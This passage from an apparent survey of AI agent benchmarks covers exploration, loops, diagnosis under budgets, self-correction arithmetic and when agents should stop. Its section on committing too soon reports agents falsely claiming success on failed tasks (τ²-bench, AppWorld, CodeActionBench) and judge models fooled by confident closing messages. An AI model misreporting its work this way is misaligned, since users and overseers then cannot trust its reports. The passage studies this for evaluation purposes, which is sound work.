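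In five of its ten runs with the basic prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half. A standard bandit algorithm had this problem in 2% of runs. The only setup that worked well combined GPT-4 with a hint, a summary of each button's average and step-by-step reasoning. In longer runs of 200 rounds, this setup never pressed the best button in the second half of 3% of runs, compared with 12% without the summary.

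Krishnamurthy and colleagues also counted a model as failing if it kept pressing all the buttons about equally often. That is a failure when every press counts towards the score, but testing the buttons equally is a sensible strategy when only the final choice counts, as in the benchmarks here. Some of the models that failed might have passed if only their final choice had counted.

#### Getting stuck near an early find

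JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, scored models on the best solution they found within 36 to 60 queries. In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with one tall, narrow peak and several low ones. In TreeSearch, it explores branches, some of which start well but don't lead to good solutions. In MaxSatSearch, it sets 15 true-or-false variables to satisfy as many hidden conditions as possible.

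For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple program for each task. The one for HillSearch spends 80% of its queries on points spread across the whole range and the rest near the best point found so far. The researchers also split the model's 48 queries into four separate runs of 12 and kept the best result. The table shows GPT-5's scores, where 1 is the best possible.

| Task | One run of 48 queries | Four runs of 12 queries | Simple program, 48 queries |
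|---|---|---|---|
| HillSearch | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| TreeSearch | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| MaxSatSearch | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Splitting the queries can't beat the best possible single run, because a single run could make the same 48 queries. So GPT-5's large gain from splitting on TreeSearch means it used its single run badly. A fresh start helps when a model tends to stay with its first idea. If a run of 12 queries succeeds 30% of the time and a run of 48 succeeds 50% of the time, four short runs give a 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% chance that at least one succeeds. Picking the best run is easy here, because each query reveals the true value of the solution.

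Summaries helped too. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 0.33 on HillSearch, and 0.62 when the harness regularly replaced its history with a summary that included the unexplored gaps. This is some evidence that the model had trouble using what it had already seen, but the summaries may also have helped by suggesting where to look next.

These results probably make exploration look harder than it is in most benchmarks. JafariRaviz and colleagues deliberately built traps into the tasks and chose programs that suited those traps. They also ran GPT-5, which is no longer a leading model, with minimal reasoning.

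#### Testing the same thing again

A more recent experiment found that models can also use too much of their budget confirming earlier results. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a protein laboratory in which an agent gets 15 rounds of four measurements, then names one candidate and is scored only on that candidate's true quality. There are 160,000 candidates, each with a four-letter name, and only 7% work at all. The measurements are noisy, with a typical error of about 7%.

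Simple regret here has two parts. Exploration loss is the difference in quality between the best candidate that exists and the best one the agent tested. Selection loss is the difference in quality between the best one the agent tested and the one it finally names. Testing a candidate again reduces selection loss but leaves fewer measurements for new candidates.

The table gives the results on an artificial set of candidates. Every agent started with a candidate worth 6.87, and the best one was worth 8.76. The scripted rule retests its best candidate a fixed number of times each round and otherwise guesses candidates that differ from it by one letter.

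| Agent | Share of measurements spent on re-tests | Quality of final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 |

The models' final choices were almost equally good, but for different reasons, which the final scores don't show. The three models that re-tested most picked almost perfectly among the candidates they had measured, but had measured too few. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the scripted rule, then lost more when choosing (0.38 against 0.23) because it often relied on a single reading.

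The models that re-tested too much seem to have done so because they failed to come up with new candidates. On data from a real protein, DeepSeek V3.1 tried only 2.4 different candidates on average in 60 measurements. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced re-testing in all three and, on that protein, greatly improved the final choices of two. Giving them a running summary of their readings hardly changed how often they re-tested, so losing track of earlier readings probably wasn't the main cause.

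Even when the readings were exact, these three models used between half and nearly all of their measurements for re-tests. Re-testing would waste rounds in a database task, where a repeated query can't return anything new.

The comparison somewhat favours the scripted rule, because Karim and Keon chose its number of re-tests after seeing which setting worked best. The models also had no tools, so they couldn't write a program to plan their measurements. On the real protein, GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher than the rule, at 6.36 against 6.09, though this lead is uncertain.

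### Measuring loops and stagnation

*TIDE* (2026) provides ways to measure whether an agent's rounds are achieving anything. It tested 17 models in five environments, including ALFWorld's household and WebShop's online store. One of its measures, the "area under variation", is the average height of the capability curve up to a chosen number of rounds, *t*_max:

AUV = (1/*t*_max) × Σ (*P*_*t* + *P*_(*t*+1))/2, summed from *t* = 0 to *t*_max − 1,

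where *P*_*t* is the share of tasks solved within *t* rounds. Agents that succeed early get a higher AUV. In ALFWorld, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved 80.7% of the tasks, but Gemini had a higher AUV (62.9 against 59.0) because it solved them sooner.

Which agent ranks higher by AUV can depend on *t*_max. In the earlier example, agent X was right 60% of the time after three rounds and agent Y 80% after five. With *t*_max = 10, X has an AUV of 45 and Y has 44. With *t*_max = 20, Y leads by 62 to 52.5. *TIDE* sets *t*_max at roughly the point where the models stop improving, which ranges from 15 rounds in WebShop to 60 in ALFWorld. AUV is a useful summary, but a plot of the whole curve is more informative.

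The "loop ratio" is the share of all actions that an agent spends immediately repeating a cycle, which is a series of actions that brings the environment back to an earlier state. A cycle repeated this way is called a loop. Going back once doesn't count, since an agent may need to return before it can try another path.

In WebShop, 36.7% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's actions were in loops, compared with 5.7% for the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever looped in any of the five environments. Looping was therefore mostly a weakness of smaller models in these tests, although some larger ones also looped.

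An agent can avoid loops and still explore poorly, for example by searching one cupboard after another that doesn't hold what it needs. In ALFWorld, Phi-4 spent 0.2% of its actions in loops but solved only 25% of the tasks.

Loops are also associated with failure in OSWorld, where agents operate a computer through its screen. The AUV of UI-TARS-72B-DPO was 26.3 in runs without loops and 5.3 in runs with them. This doesn't show how much the loops themselves lowered the AUV, because an agent is more likely to get stuck on a task it couldn't have solved anyway.

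*TIDE* also measures how much agents rely on their history by removing all of it except the task and the latest reply. In ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V3.2's AUV fell from 59.0 to zero. In FrozenLake, a puzzle the agent can solve from the current view, it fell only from 73.1 to 69.3, and a few models did better without their history. Exploration is useful only if the agent can still use its findings later, which matters most when the environment reveals information a little at a time.

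### Diagnosis with limited questions or money

Medical diagnosis is a natural test of exploration, since a doctor has to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order. In *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2024) had one language model play the doctor, a second play the patient and a third report test results. The doctor model could make up to 20 requests before it had to give a diagnosis.

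GPT-4 was right in 52% of cases with 20 requests but only 25% with 10. The researchers suggest that with 10 it hadn't gathered enough information. With 30 requests its accuracy fell slightly, perhaps because the conversation became harder to follow. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, includes the test with a default limit of 20 turns and uses a language model to mark each diagnosis as right or wrong.

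*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) charges for information instead of limiting the number of rounds. Its benchmark, SDBench, uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The agent starts with a few sentences about the patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to one diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper, which has the full case file, answers the requests. A series of questions counts as a visit and costs $300, and each test has a price based on a US health system's list.

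At first the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when the agent ordered a test that wasn't in the file, which told the agent that the original doctors hadn't needed that test. Nori and colleagues therefore had the Gatekeeper invent a result consistent with the case. *MeDxAgent* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 4,421 cases, restricts its simulated patient to the case description, so the patient often says "I don't know". This restriction prevents the patient from revealing the diagnosis, but an "I don't know" may give the same kind of hint as "Not Available".

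The table shows SDBench's results. The MAI-DxO system has one model, here OpenAI's o3, play a panel of five doctors. One doctor tracks the most likely diagnoses, another challenges the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests that would reveal little.

| Agent | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
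| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 21 general physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |

MAI-DxO with a budget was about as accurate as o3 alone for less than a third of the cost, so o3 could have gathered information far more efficiently. In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, confirmed the answer, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

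A round limit wouldn't have rewarded this, because a question and a brain scan would each have used one round. It might even have favoured ordering many tests at once, since SDBench lets an agent put several tests in one message. (The physicians' score isn't a fair measure of medical practice. They were generalists working on unusually hard cases, and the researchers asked them not to search the internet or use other references.)

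Some newer benchmarks also check how the agent reached its diagnosis, so a lucky guess after a careless examination does not pass. *KlinikeBench* (2026) reports a strict pass rate alongside separate scores for the diagnosis, the required tools and the questions a doctor must ask. One model that the researchers had trained for diagnosis was correct in 44% of cases but had a strict pass rate of only 10%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest strict pass rate among the models with known prices, at 29.4%.

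## Correcting mistakes before the answer is final

An agent that has found an answer can submit it immediately or check it for mistakes first. It can base corrections on its own review of the answer, output from the environment or a grader's verdict.

In intrinsic self-correction, the agent reconsiders its answer without new information. It might reread its SQL and notice that it sorted the rows the wrong way. Environment feedback adds information, such as an error message, an empty result or a failed test that the agent ran itself. The agent in the Olympic medals example used environment feedback when it got no results for "United States" and tried "USA". With a grader's verdict, the agent learns that the answer it submitted is wrong. MINT's simulated user gives this verdict before the second attempt.

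When a benchmark accepts one final answer, an agent can correct mistakes before submitting, either by reviewing its own work without outside feedback (intrinsic self-correction) or by using feedback from the environment. It cannot use the grader's verdict to correct its answer, because submitting ends the episode.

Intrinsic self-correction and environment feedback can overlap. In LifelongAgentBench's Error Case 1, the agent's query returned four rows, and the agent corrected it to return ten. The database hadn't reported an error. The four rows were evidence from the environment, but the agent had to notice for itself that there were too few.

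### When a revision helps

Suppose an agent's first answer is right with probability *p*, and the agent revises every answer once. Let *f* be the share of wrong answers that the revision fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it breaks. The right answers after the revision are those that were right and stayed right, plus those that were wrong and got fixed:

accuracy after one revision = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

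An agent that gets 70 of 100 tasks right before revising (*p* = 0.7) and then corrects 30% of its wrong answers (*f* = 0.3) gains 9 right answers. If revising also makes 10% of its right answers wrong (*b* = 0.10), it loses 7, and accuracy rises to 72%. If *b* = 0.15, it loses 10.5 on average, and accuracy falls to 68.5%. Accuracy stays the same when *pb* = (1 − *p*)*f*, which here gives *b* = 0.09/0.7, or about 0.129.

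Better agents can break only a smaller share of their right answers before revision lowers their score, because they have fewer mistakes to fix and more right answers to break. With *f* still at 0.3, the break-even value of *b* is 0.30 for an agent that starts at 50% and only 0.016 for one that starts at 95%.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured these rates for open models on questions that need no tools. Two of Meta's models each fixed 35% of their wrong answers, but one gained accuracy overall and the other lost it. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17% accuracy on school arithmetic problems and gained 25.5 points, even though it broke 19% of its right answers. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89% on yes-or-no questions about short texts and lost 1.1 points, because it broke 5.4% of its right answers and its break-even value was 4.2%.

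Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Zhang tried five wordings of the request to revise with 11 models on the yes-or-no questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, while under stronger encouragement to switch answers, models changed more right answers to wrong ones than they corrected.

An agent would normally revise only when it suspects a mistake, so *f* and *b* depend on how accurate its suspicions are. Zhang tested this by training a classifier to decide which answers the model should revise. On the yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 81% to 72% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86% when it revised only those the classifier selected. On a causal reasoning task, Qwen3-Coder-30B's score rose from 56% to 84% when it revised every answer, but stayed at 56% with the classifier. Zhang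 describes the classifier results as exploratory.

### What a check costs

The formula leaves out the round limit. Intrinsic self-correction needn't use a round, because the model can reconsider its answer while writing its next message. Getting feedback from the environment always uses at least one round, because the agent has to act and see the result.

Suppose an agent always spends one round on a check, and in a share *u* of episodes it has no round to spare and never submits. If unfinished work scores zero and these episodes are otherwise typical, the score is

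(1 − *u*) × [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

In the example where checking raises accuracy from 70% to 72%, the gain disappears once *u* exceeds 2.8%. The agent in LifelongAgentBench's Error Case 3 ran out of rounds while trying to check its work. An agent that counts its rounds can avoid this by skipping the check when only one is left.

Checking also takes rounds away from exploration, and a round is often more useful before the first answer than after it. In the medals example, listing the country's spellings before the first query helped more than retrying after an empty result.

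### Self-correction without new information

Early work reported that language models improved when they critiqued and revised their own answers. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that without outside feedback, models often failed to improve their answers on reasoning tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues describe this history in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) and note that some of the reported gains depended on access to the correct answers.

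That access greatly affects the score. If the harness prompts for a revision only when the answer is wrong, *b* is zero. In the example with *p* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.3, accuracy then rises to 79% instead of 72%, although the model is no better at correcting itself.

Stav and colleagues tested five newer models on tasks where revision seemed likely to help. One task was SAT, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Others came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of reasoning problems. The model saw only the question, its own answer and, on the harder question sets, its own critique.

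The table shows two of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the shares of answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. "Gemini Pro" is Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT and BBEH, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE.

| Model and task | Before | After | Wrong answers fixed (*f*) | Right answers broken (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
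| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE multiple choice | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Gemini Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3% |
| Gemini Pro, HLE multiple choice | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

SAT solutions are hard to find, but a model can check one easily by going through the conditions one at a time. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average across the five models and hardly ever made a right answer wrong.

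On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones when it revised them, but its score still rose by 2.5 points because only 11% of its first answers had been right. Many of those were probably lucky guesses, so the revision may mostly have replaced one guess with another. The gain is also small enough to be due to chance.

Within BBEH, the gains were larger on problems that two language models rated as easy to check or as needing a lot of reasoning. The change in score ranged from a gain of 16 points on logic puzzles to a loss of 4 points on film recommendations.

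Wordle comes closest to a benchmark with few rounds. The player has six guesses at a hidden word and gets feedback after each one. The models reconsidered every guess before making it, so revising didn't use up any guesses. On a scale where 1 means solving the puzzle on the first guess, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's average score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0.31 to 0.37. The other three models showed no clear change.

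Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with letting the model think longer before its first answer, so extra thinking may explain some of the gains. But the difference between SAT and the other tasks suggests that the value of rechecking depends on what the agent has to check. In a database task, an agent can confirm that it has ten rows in descending order much more easily than it can confirm that it understood the question.

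A separate program can also help by finding likely mistakes, so that the model only has to correct them. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, trained a small classifier to flag maths solutions that were probably wrong. A second small program chose where to cut off the model's reasoning, and the model continued from there after a new message, "Resolve this concisely." Average accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 37.1% when a similar budget went to more attempts.

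But some of that gain may not have come from fixing mistakes. The classifier automatically flagged every attempt without a readable answer, and the request to be concise may have helped those attempts finish within the token limit.

### Whether agents notice their mistakes

Coding agents can run their code, and they often correct it before they finish. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested models without feedback from running code, so its results don't show how well agents correct their code when they have that feedback. *Termination Lag* gives some evidence on this. The first edit was already correct in 38% to 82% of the runs that reached a correct patch, depending on the setting. In the rest, the agent had to fix or complete its first version.

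*When to Intervene?* (2026) compares 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none, and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. Easier tasks probably make both recovery and success more likely, so these figures don't measure how much recovery itself helps. Still, fixing some errors appears to be of little use if others remain.

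Mistakes that the agent's own tests miss are much harder to find. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied such mistakes in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* using BOBA-Bench, which draws on the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. It has 280 chains, each with 20 requests for changes to the same project. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests check its work on each request, but the agent never learns the results.

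When the ten models received requests one at a time, they completed 95% of them on average. They completed only 51% of the chains, where a chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the tests.

Cuadron and Gupta also asked the models to judge finished implementations, half of which were wrong. The models could write and run their own tests, but they were right only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Seven of the ten models accepted at least 77% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all GPT models, caught more mistakes but also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct implementations.

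Models were not better at reviewing their own work. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best overall at telling correct implementations from wrong ones, but it accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 75% of other models'. The reviewers didn't know who had written the code. An agent can't fix a mistake it doesn't notice, so this kind of review could give an *f* of at most 0.09, even if every repair worked. Opus 5.5 completed 84% of its requests in the chains, and the review could raise that figure by at most 0.16 × 0.09, or 1.4 percentage points.

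An agent had already submitted the experiment's wrong implementations as finished, so it had probably fixed the more obvious mistakes. Opus 5.5 therefore doesn't necessarily miss 91% of all its mistakes.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports better results from review than BOBA-Bench does. In its comparison of 17 ways of checking work across seven coding models, a separate critic improved accuracy on two coding benchmarks at a reasonable cost. The results may differ because these critics guide a revision, while BOBA-Bench's reviewers only accept or reject. A critic that misjudges whether the code works overall can still point to a real bug.

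### What an outside verdict adds

In another BOBA-Bench experiment, the harness told the agent whenever its code failed the hidden tests. The message said only that an external check had failed and asked the agent to fix the code. The agent then got one repair session before the next request. (Cuadron and Gupta call this a "round", but it can include dozens of model calls.)

The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, though the effect varied widely. The table shows four of the ten models.

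| Model | Chains completed, no message | Chains completed, with message | Chains where a working test broke, no message | Chains where a working test broke, with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 47.9% |

GPT-6 Astra leads GLM-5.3 by 5 points without the message and trails by 15 with it. The 5-point gap could be chance, but the 15-point gap is too large for that. Letting agents respond to a verdict can therefore change which agent scores higher.

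Specific feedback helped more than repeating the verdict. For Claude Opus 5.5, one message with only the verdict led to a repair in 16.8% of cases, and allowing up to four such messages raised this to 28.8%. A single message naming the failed tests led to a repair in 44.5% of cases. An agent that can run useful tests during an episode may be able to get this kind of information without a grader.

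The harness also sent some false alarms, which show how often agents break correct code when they try to fix it. When the original conversation continued, GPT-5.6 Sol broke correct code after 1.4% of false alarms and GPT-6 Astra after 1.7%. Both almost always changed the code, but it still passed. In new conversations, where the agent no longer had its earlier reasoning, the breakage rate ranged from 3.5% to 11.4% across the models with results.

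Even a small *b* matters when most of the work is already right. In the continued conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 30% of its mistakes after one true alarm. Suppose it gets 95% of requests right at first and the harness sends an alarm every time. The repairs would add 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, or 1.5 points. With *b* = 0.014, the damage would subtract 0.95 × 0.014 ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 points.

The false-alarm experiment fits this estimate. On 100 chains, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 44 without any messages and 60 when every alarm was true. When half of its correct submissions also triggered an alarm, it completed only 47, so most of the benefit came from knowing which work to reopen.

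### Three attempts with test results

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has 20 large programming tasks that would each take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average. Feng and colleagues gave agents three attempts at each task and showed them the test results from the previous attempt. They call this "self-correction", but the new information comes from the grader.

The table compares it with three independent attempts, at least one of which had to succeed, and with a single attempt that started from a human-written plan.

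| Model | One attempt | Three independent attempts | Three attempts with test results | One attempt with a human plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.7% | 25.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |

Extra attempts alone explain only a small part of the gain from retrying with test results. Three independent attempts added 5 points for GPT-5.3-Codex and 8 for Claude Opus 4.6, while three attempts with test results added 25 and 38.

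The human plan worked about as well as the test results and took less than half the time. Starting with the right approach can therefore save rounds of repair, but the agent gets that approach from a person.

Most of the improvement came in the second attempt, and some agents broke working features in the third. The share of tasks in which all existing features still worked fell from 85% to 80% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and from 95% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6, but rose from 95% to 100% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

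Each of these changes is one task out of 20, so they are weak evidence that a third attempt does harm. BOBA-Bench gives better evidence of the risk. With the failure message, the share of chains in which a working test broke rose for all ten models, and for four of them the increase was too large to be chance.

### When more rounds stop helping

The revision formula can also predict the effect of several rounds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, assume that *f* and *b* stay the same in every round. They build on *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which measures how often models keep right answers and fix wrong ones. If *A*_*t* is the accuracy after *t* revisions, then

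*A*_*t* = *C* − (1 − *b* − *f*)^*t* × (*C* − *p*), where *C* = *f*/(*f* + *b*).

If each revision fixes a fraction *f* of the wrong answers and breaks a fraction *b* of the right ones, accuracy moves towards *C* = *f*/(*f* + *b*), whatever the starting accuracy. With *f* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.10, *C* is 75%, and an agent that starts at 70% reaches 72.0%, then 73.2%, then 73.9%. With *b* = 0.15, *C* is 66.7%, so each revision lowers the same agent's accuracy. If *b* is zero, as when a perfect grader prevents any right answer from being changed, accuracy approaches 100%.

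The theory's predictions closely matched the results of five rounds of revision in tests of eight models on eight datasets, which were mostly questions and short problems. The theory fits agents less well.

Cuadron and Gupta repeated the bare failure message up to eight times and stopped as soon as the code passed, so *b* was effectively zero. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 30% of its mistakes in the first session. At that rate it would have fixed 94% (1 − 0.7⁸) after eight sessions, but it fixed only 54%. In the second session it fixed 12% of the remaining mistakes. *f* fell from one session to the next, probably because the model fixed the easier mistakes first.

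Repeated review can even make results worse. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for five planted errors in each of 30 pieces of work (code, documents and presentation scripts). A single review had an F1 score of 0.376, a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false reports. Adding a second round lowered the score to between 0.263 and 0.303 in the three versions tested. The best of these found an average of 3.0 errors per piece, up from 2.6, but false reports rose from 5.2 to 8.5.

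In a small pilot, a third round lowered the score further. Song's experiment tested one model on a review task, not agents completing work. The later reviewers also had to look for new errors, which encourages false reports more than asking whether an answer is right would.

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, extra review rounds or additional critics raised coding agents' average accuracy on one benchmark by up to 3.5 points. That gain is small compared with what agents got from test results in LongCLI-Bench.

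### What a low round limit hides

Agents can need more rounds to recover from an error than a strict benchmark allows. In *GTAGym* (2026), a benchmark of video game tasks, agents recovered from 31.7% of their first errors within ten decisions. The rate was 65.7% for Astra and 21.6% for Kimi. A three-round limit could cut off many of these recoveries and would hide much of the difference between the two models.

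Fixing a mistake can take many calls even when the agent has its location. In an example from *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, GPT-6.1 Sol had the location of an earlier error and still needed 14 calls to fix it and tell the user.

A low limit on rounds is better at showing whether an agent's first attempts are right. When nobody will check the work, an agent that seldom makes mistakes may be more useful than one that recovers well after a warning. In BOBA-Bench, a request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from sound code.

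Evaluators can measure both abilities by secretly grading the intermediate answers in a longer run, much as *Termination Lag* does with patches. These grades show how often the agent's first answer was right, how often it corrected a wrong answer, and how often it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

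## Deciding when to commit

An agent that has an answer can submit it or spend another round trying to improve it. It should submit when its present chance of being right is at least the chance it can expect after another round, minus an allowance for using that round and for the risk of running out of rounds before it submits. This is an optimal stopping problem. Abraham Wald studied an early example in his 1947 work on statistical tests, weighing the risk of a wrong conclusion against the cost of more samples. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) applied the same mathematics to a language model that decides when a salesperson should give up on a customer.

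Let *p* be the chance that the current answer is right, and let *V*_*k*(*p*) be the best achievable result with *k* messages left, counting the one that submits. Then

*V*_1(*p*) = *p*, and *V*_*k*(*p*) = max(*p*, E[*V*_(*k*−1)(*p*′)] − *c*).

Here *p*′ is the chance of being right after the next round, E is the average over the possible results of that round, and *c* is the penalty for using the round. If several actions are possible, the agent takes the one with the highest average. In pass-or-fail benchmarks, *c* is normally zero, because a success in round three counts as much as a success in round one.

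Each value depends on the one after it, so the calculation starts from the last round. We can use the agent from the revision example, which is right 70% of the time. When it revises, it fixes 30% of its wrong answers and breaks 10% of its right ones. We assume that a revision uses one round, and that the agent can also spend a round on a test that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones.

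1. With one message left, the agent has to submit, and it passes 70% of the time.
2. With two messages left, a test is worthless because the agent couldn't act on the result. Revising and then submitting gives 72%.
3. With three messages left, the agent should test first. Out of 100 answers, 63 right ones and 9 wrong ones pass the test, and the agent submits these. It revises the other 28, which leaves 12.6 of them right on average. The total is 75.6%, compared with 73.2% for revising twice without a test.

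The agent is 70% confident in all three cases, but the best action differs. In *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) make a related point about rules that submit above a fixed level of confidence. A low-confidence answer may be worth testing if the agent hasn't tested it yet, and worth revising if it has just failed a test. They built controllers that do this kind of calculation and tested them with six models on nine coding benchmarks. The controllers helped most when first answers were seldom right, the final check took many resources, and the checks that took fewer resources were informative but imperfect. Simple rules were preferable when the final check took few resources or most first answers were already right.

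A limit the agent isn't told about makes early submission more attractive, because each extra round carries some chance that the harness ends the episode before the agent can submit. In the example, testing first is better than submitting immediately only if that chance is below about 6% per round.

### Committing too soon

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) names the two possible errors. "Premature termination" means stopping before the task's requirements are met, and "termination miss" means continuing after producing the final answer.

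*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an extreme case of the first error. Qwen3.7-max had to carry out a research project from start to finish. It wrote a hypothesis and a message that it was ready for the next instruction, then stopped after four turns, or about 65 seconds. It ran no experiments and scored zero.

More often, the agent does some work and then wrongly reports that it has finished. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for such reports in 9,876 customer service runs on τ²-bench. They made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also check the result. The customer's checks may not be the reason, since telecom had only 15 cases and its tasks differ in other ways. Across models, false reports ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking,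 which tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

On AppWorld, which simulates personal apps, agents reported success in 75.8% of the failed runs where they made an explicit claim. The figure comes from GPT-4o and other old models and excludes agents that always report success.

Other language models, used as judges, were poor at spotting these claims. On τ²-bench, Advani's best judge scored 0.64 and a simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges seemed to accept confident closing messages.

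*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on simulated robot tasks. Each agent made 75 attempts and had to say at the end whether it had succeeded. The grader checked only the physical outcome.

| Agent | Passed | Failed and admitted it | Failed but claimed success | Failed without a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | 55 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own harness | 37 | 14 | 13 | 11 |
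| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 34 | 12 | 11 | 18 |

Every attempt without a claim ended when it reached a limit on tool calls or simulated time. Astra was therefore better at the tasks and at recognising its failures, though 20 failures are too few to measure the latter precisely.

A false claim shows that the agent misjudged its work, but not that it stopped too early. If Opus 5 couldn't have completed a task even with unlimited extra calls, the false claim didn't lower its score.

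Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested what happens when a program refuses unsupported answers. The agent must link every claim in its answer to a recorded tool result. The program checks that the result exists and concerns the right item and dates, then recalculates the claimed value. If anything is missing, the agent must continue. Each run allowed four decisions and three more tool calls, a budget about as small as in the strictest benchmarks.

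With the check, none of the 66 runs that started with incomplete evidence ended in an unsupported answer, compared with 40 of 66 under an ordinary stopping program. But supported answers rose only from 92 to 97 out of 132 runs, including 66 that started with all the evidence they needed. Most of the runs that no longer stopped early still didn't reach a supported answer. The check used an average of 0.9 extra turns per run. It also needs a trusted list of everything the answer must contain, which was available because Liu's tasks were artificial.

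### Working on after the answer is right

An agent that continues too long wastes rounds and may spoil a correct answer. In LifelongAgentBench's Error Case 4, for example, the agent kept rewriting a correct query. *Done, But Still Working* measures this problem across about 6,000 coding runs by eight open models on SWE-bench Verified.

The researchers repeated every command from the recorded runs in an isolated copy of the project, without calling the model. After each command, they saved the patch (the agent's changes to the code). They ran the hidden tests on every distinct version and added up the token costs to that point. The agents never saw these results. The final patch matched the original recording in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that every intermediate version matched.

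As with a silent limit, this method can test any rule that only ends a run early. It is far more precise than running the agent again. In one comparison, detecting a two-point change in the share of solved tasks took 56 tasks with recorded runs and about 1,200 with new runs, which is more than the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

The main model was Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B in the simple harness mini-SWE-agent. In 60% of its runs, the project's own tests passed at some point after the agent had changed the code. The agent then ran 18 more commands on average, mostly to run further tests, write new test scripts and clean up. These commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80% to 87% of these runs, depending on the set of tasks, the agent submitted the patch it already had at that point.

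Some of the extra work was still useful. About 30% of the patches that passed the agent's own tests failed the hidden tests, so the agent had good reason to keep checking. In the other harness, SWE-agent, the extra work after the first pass fixed 24 failing patches and broke only three passing ones.

### What an earlier stop would cost

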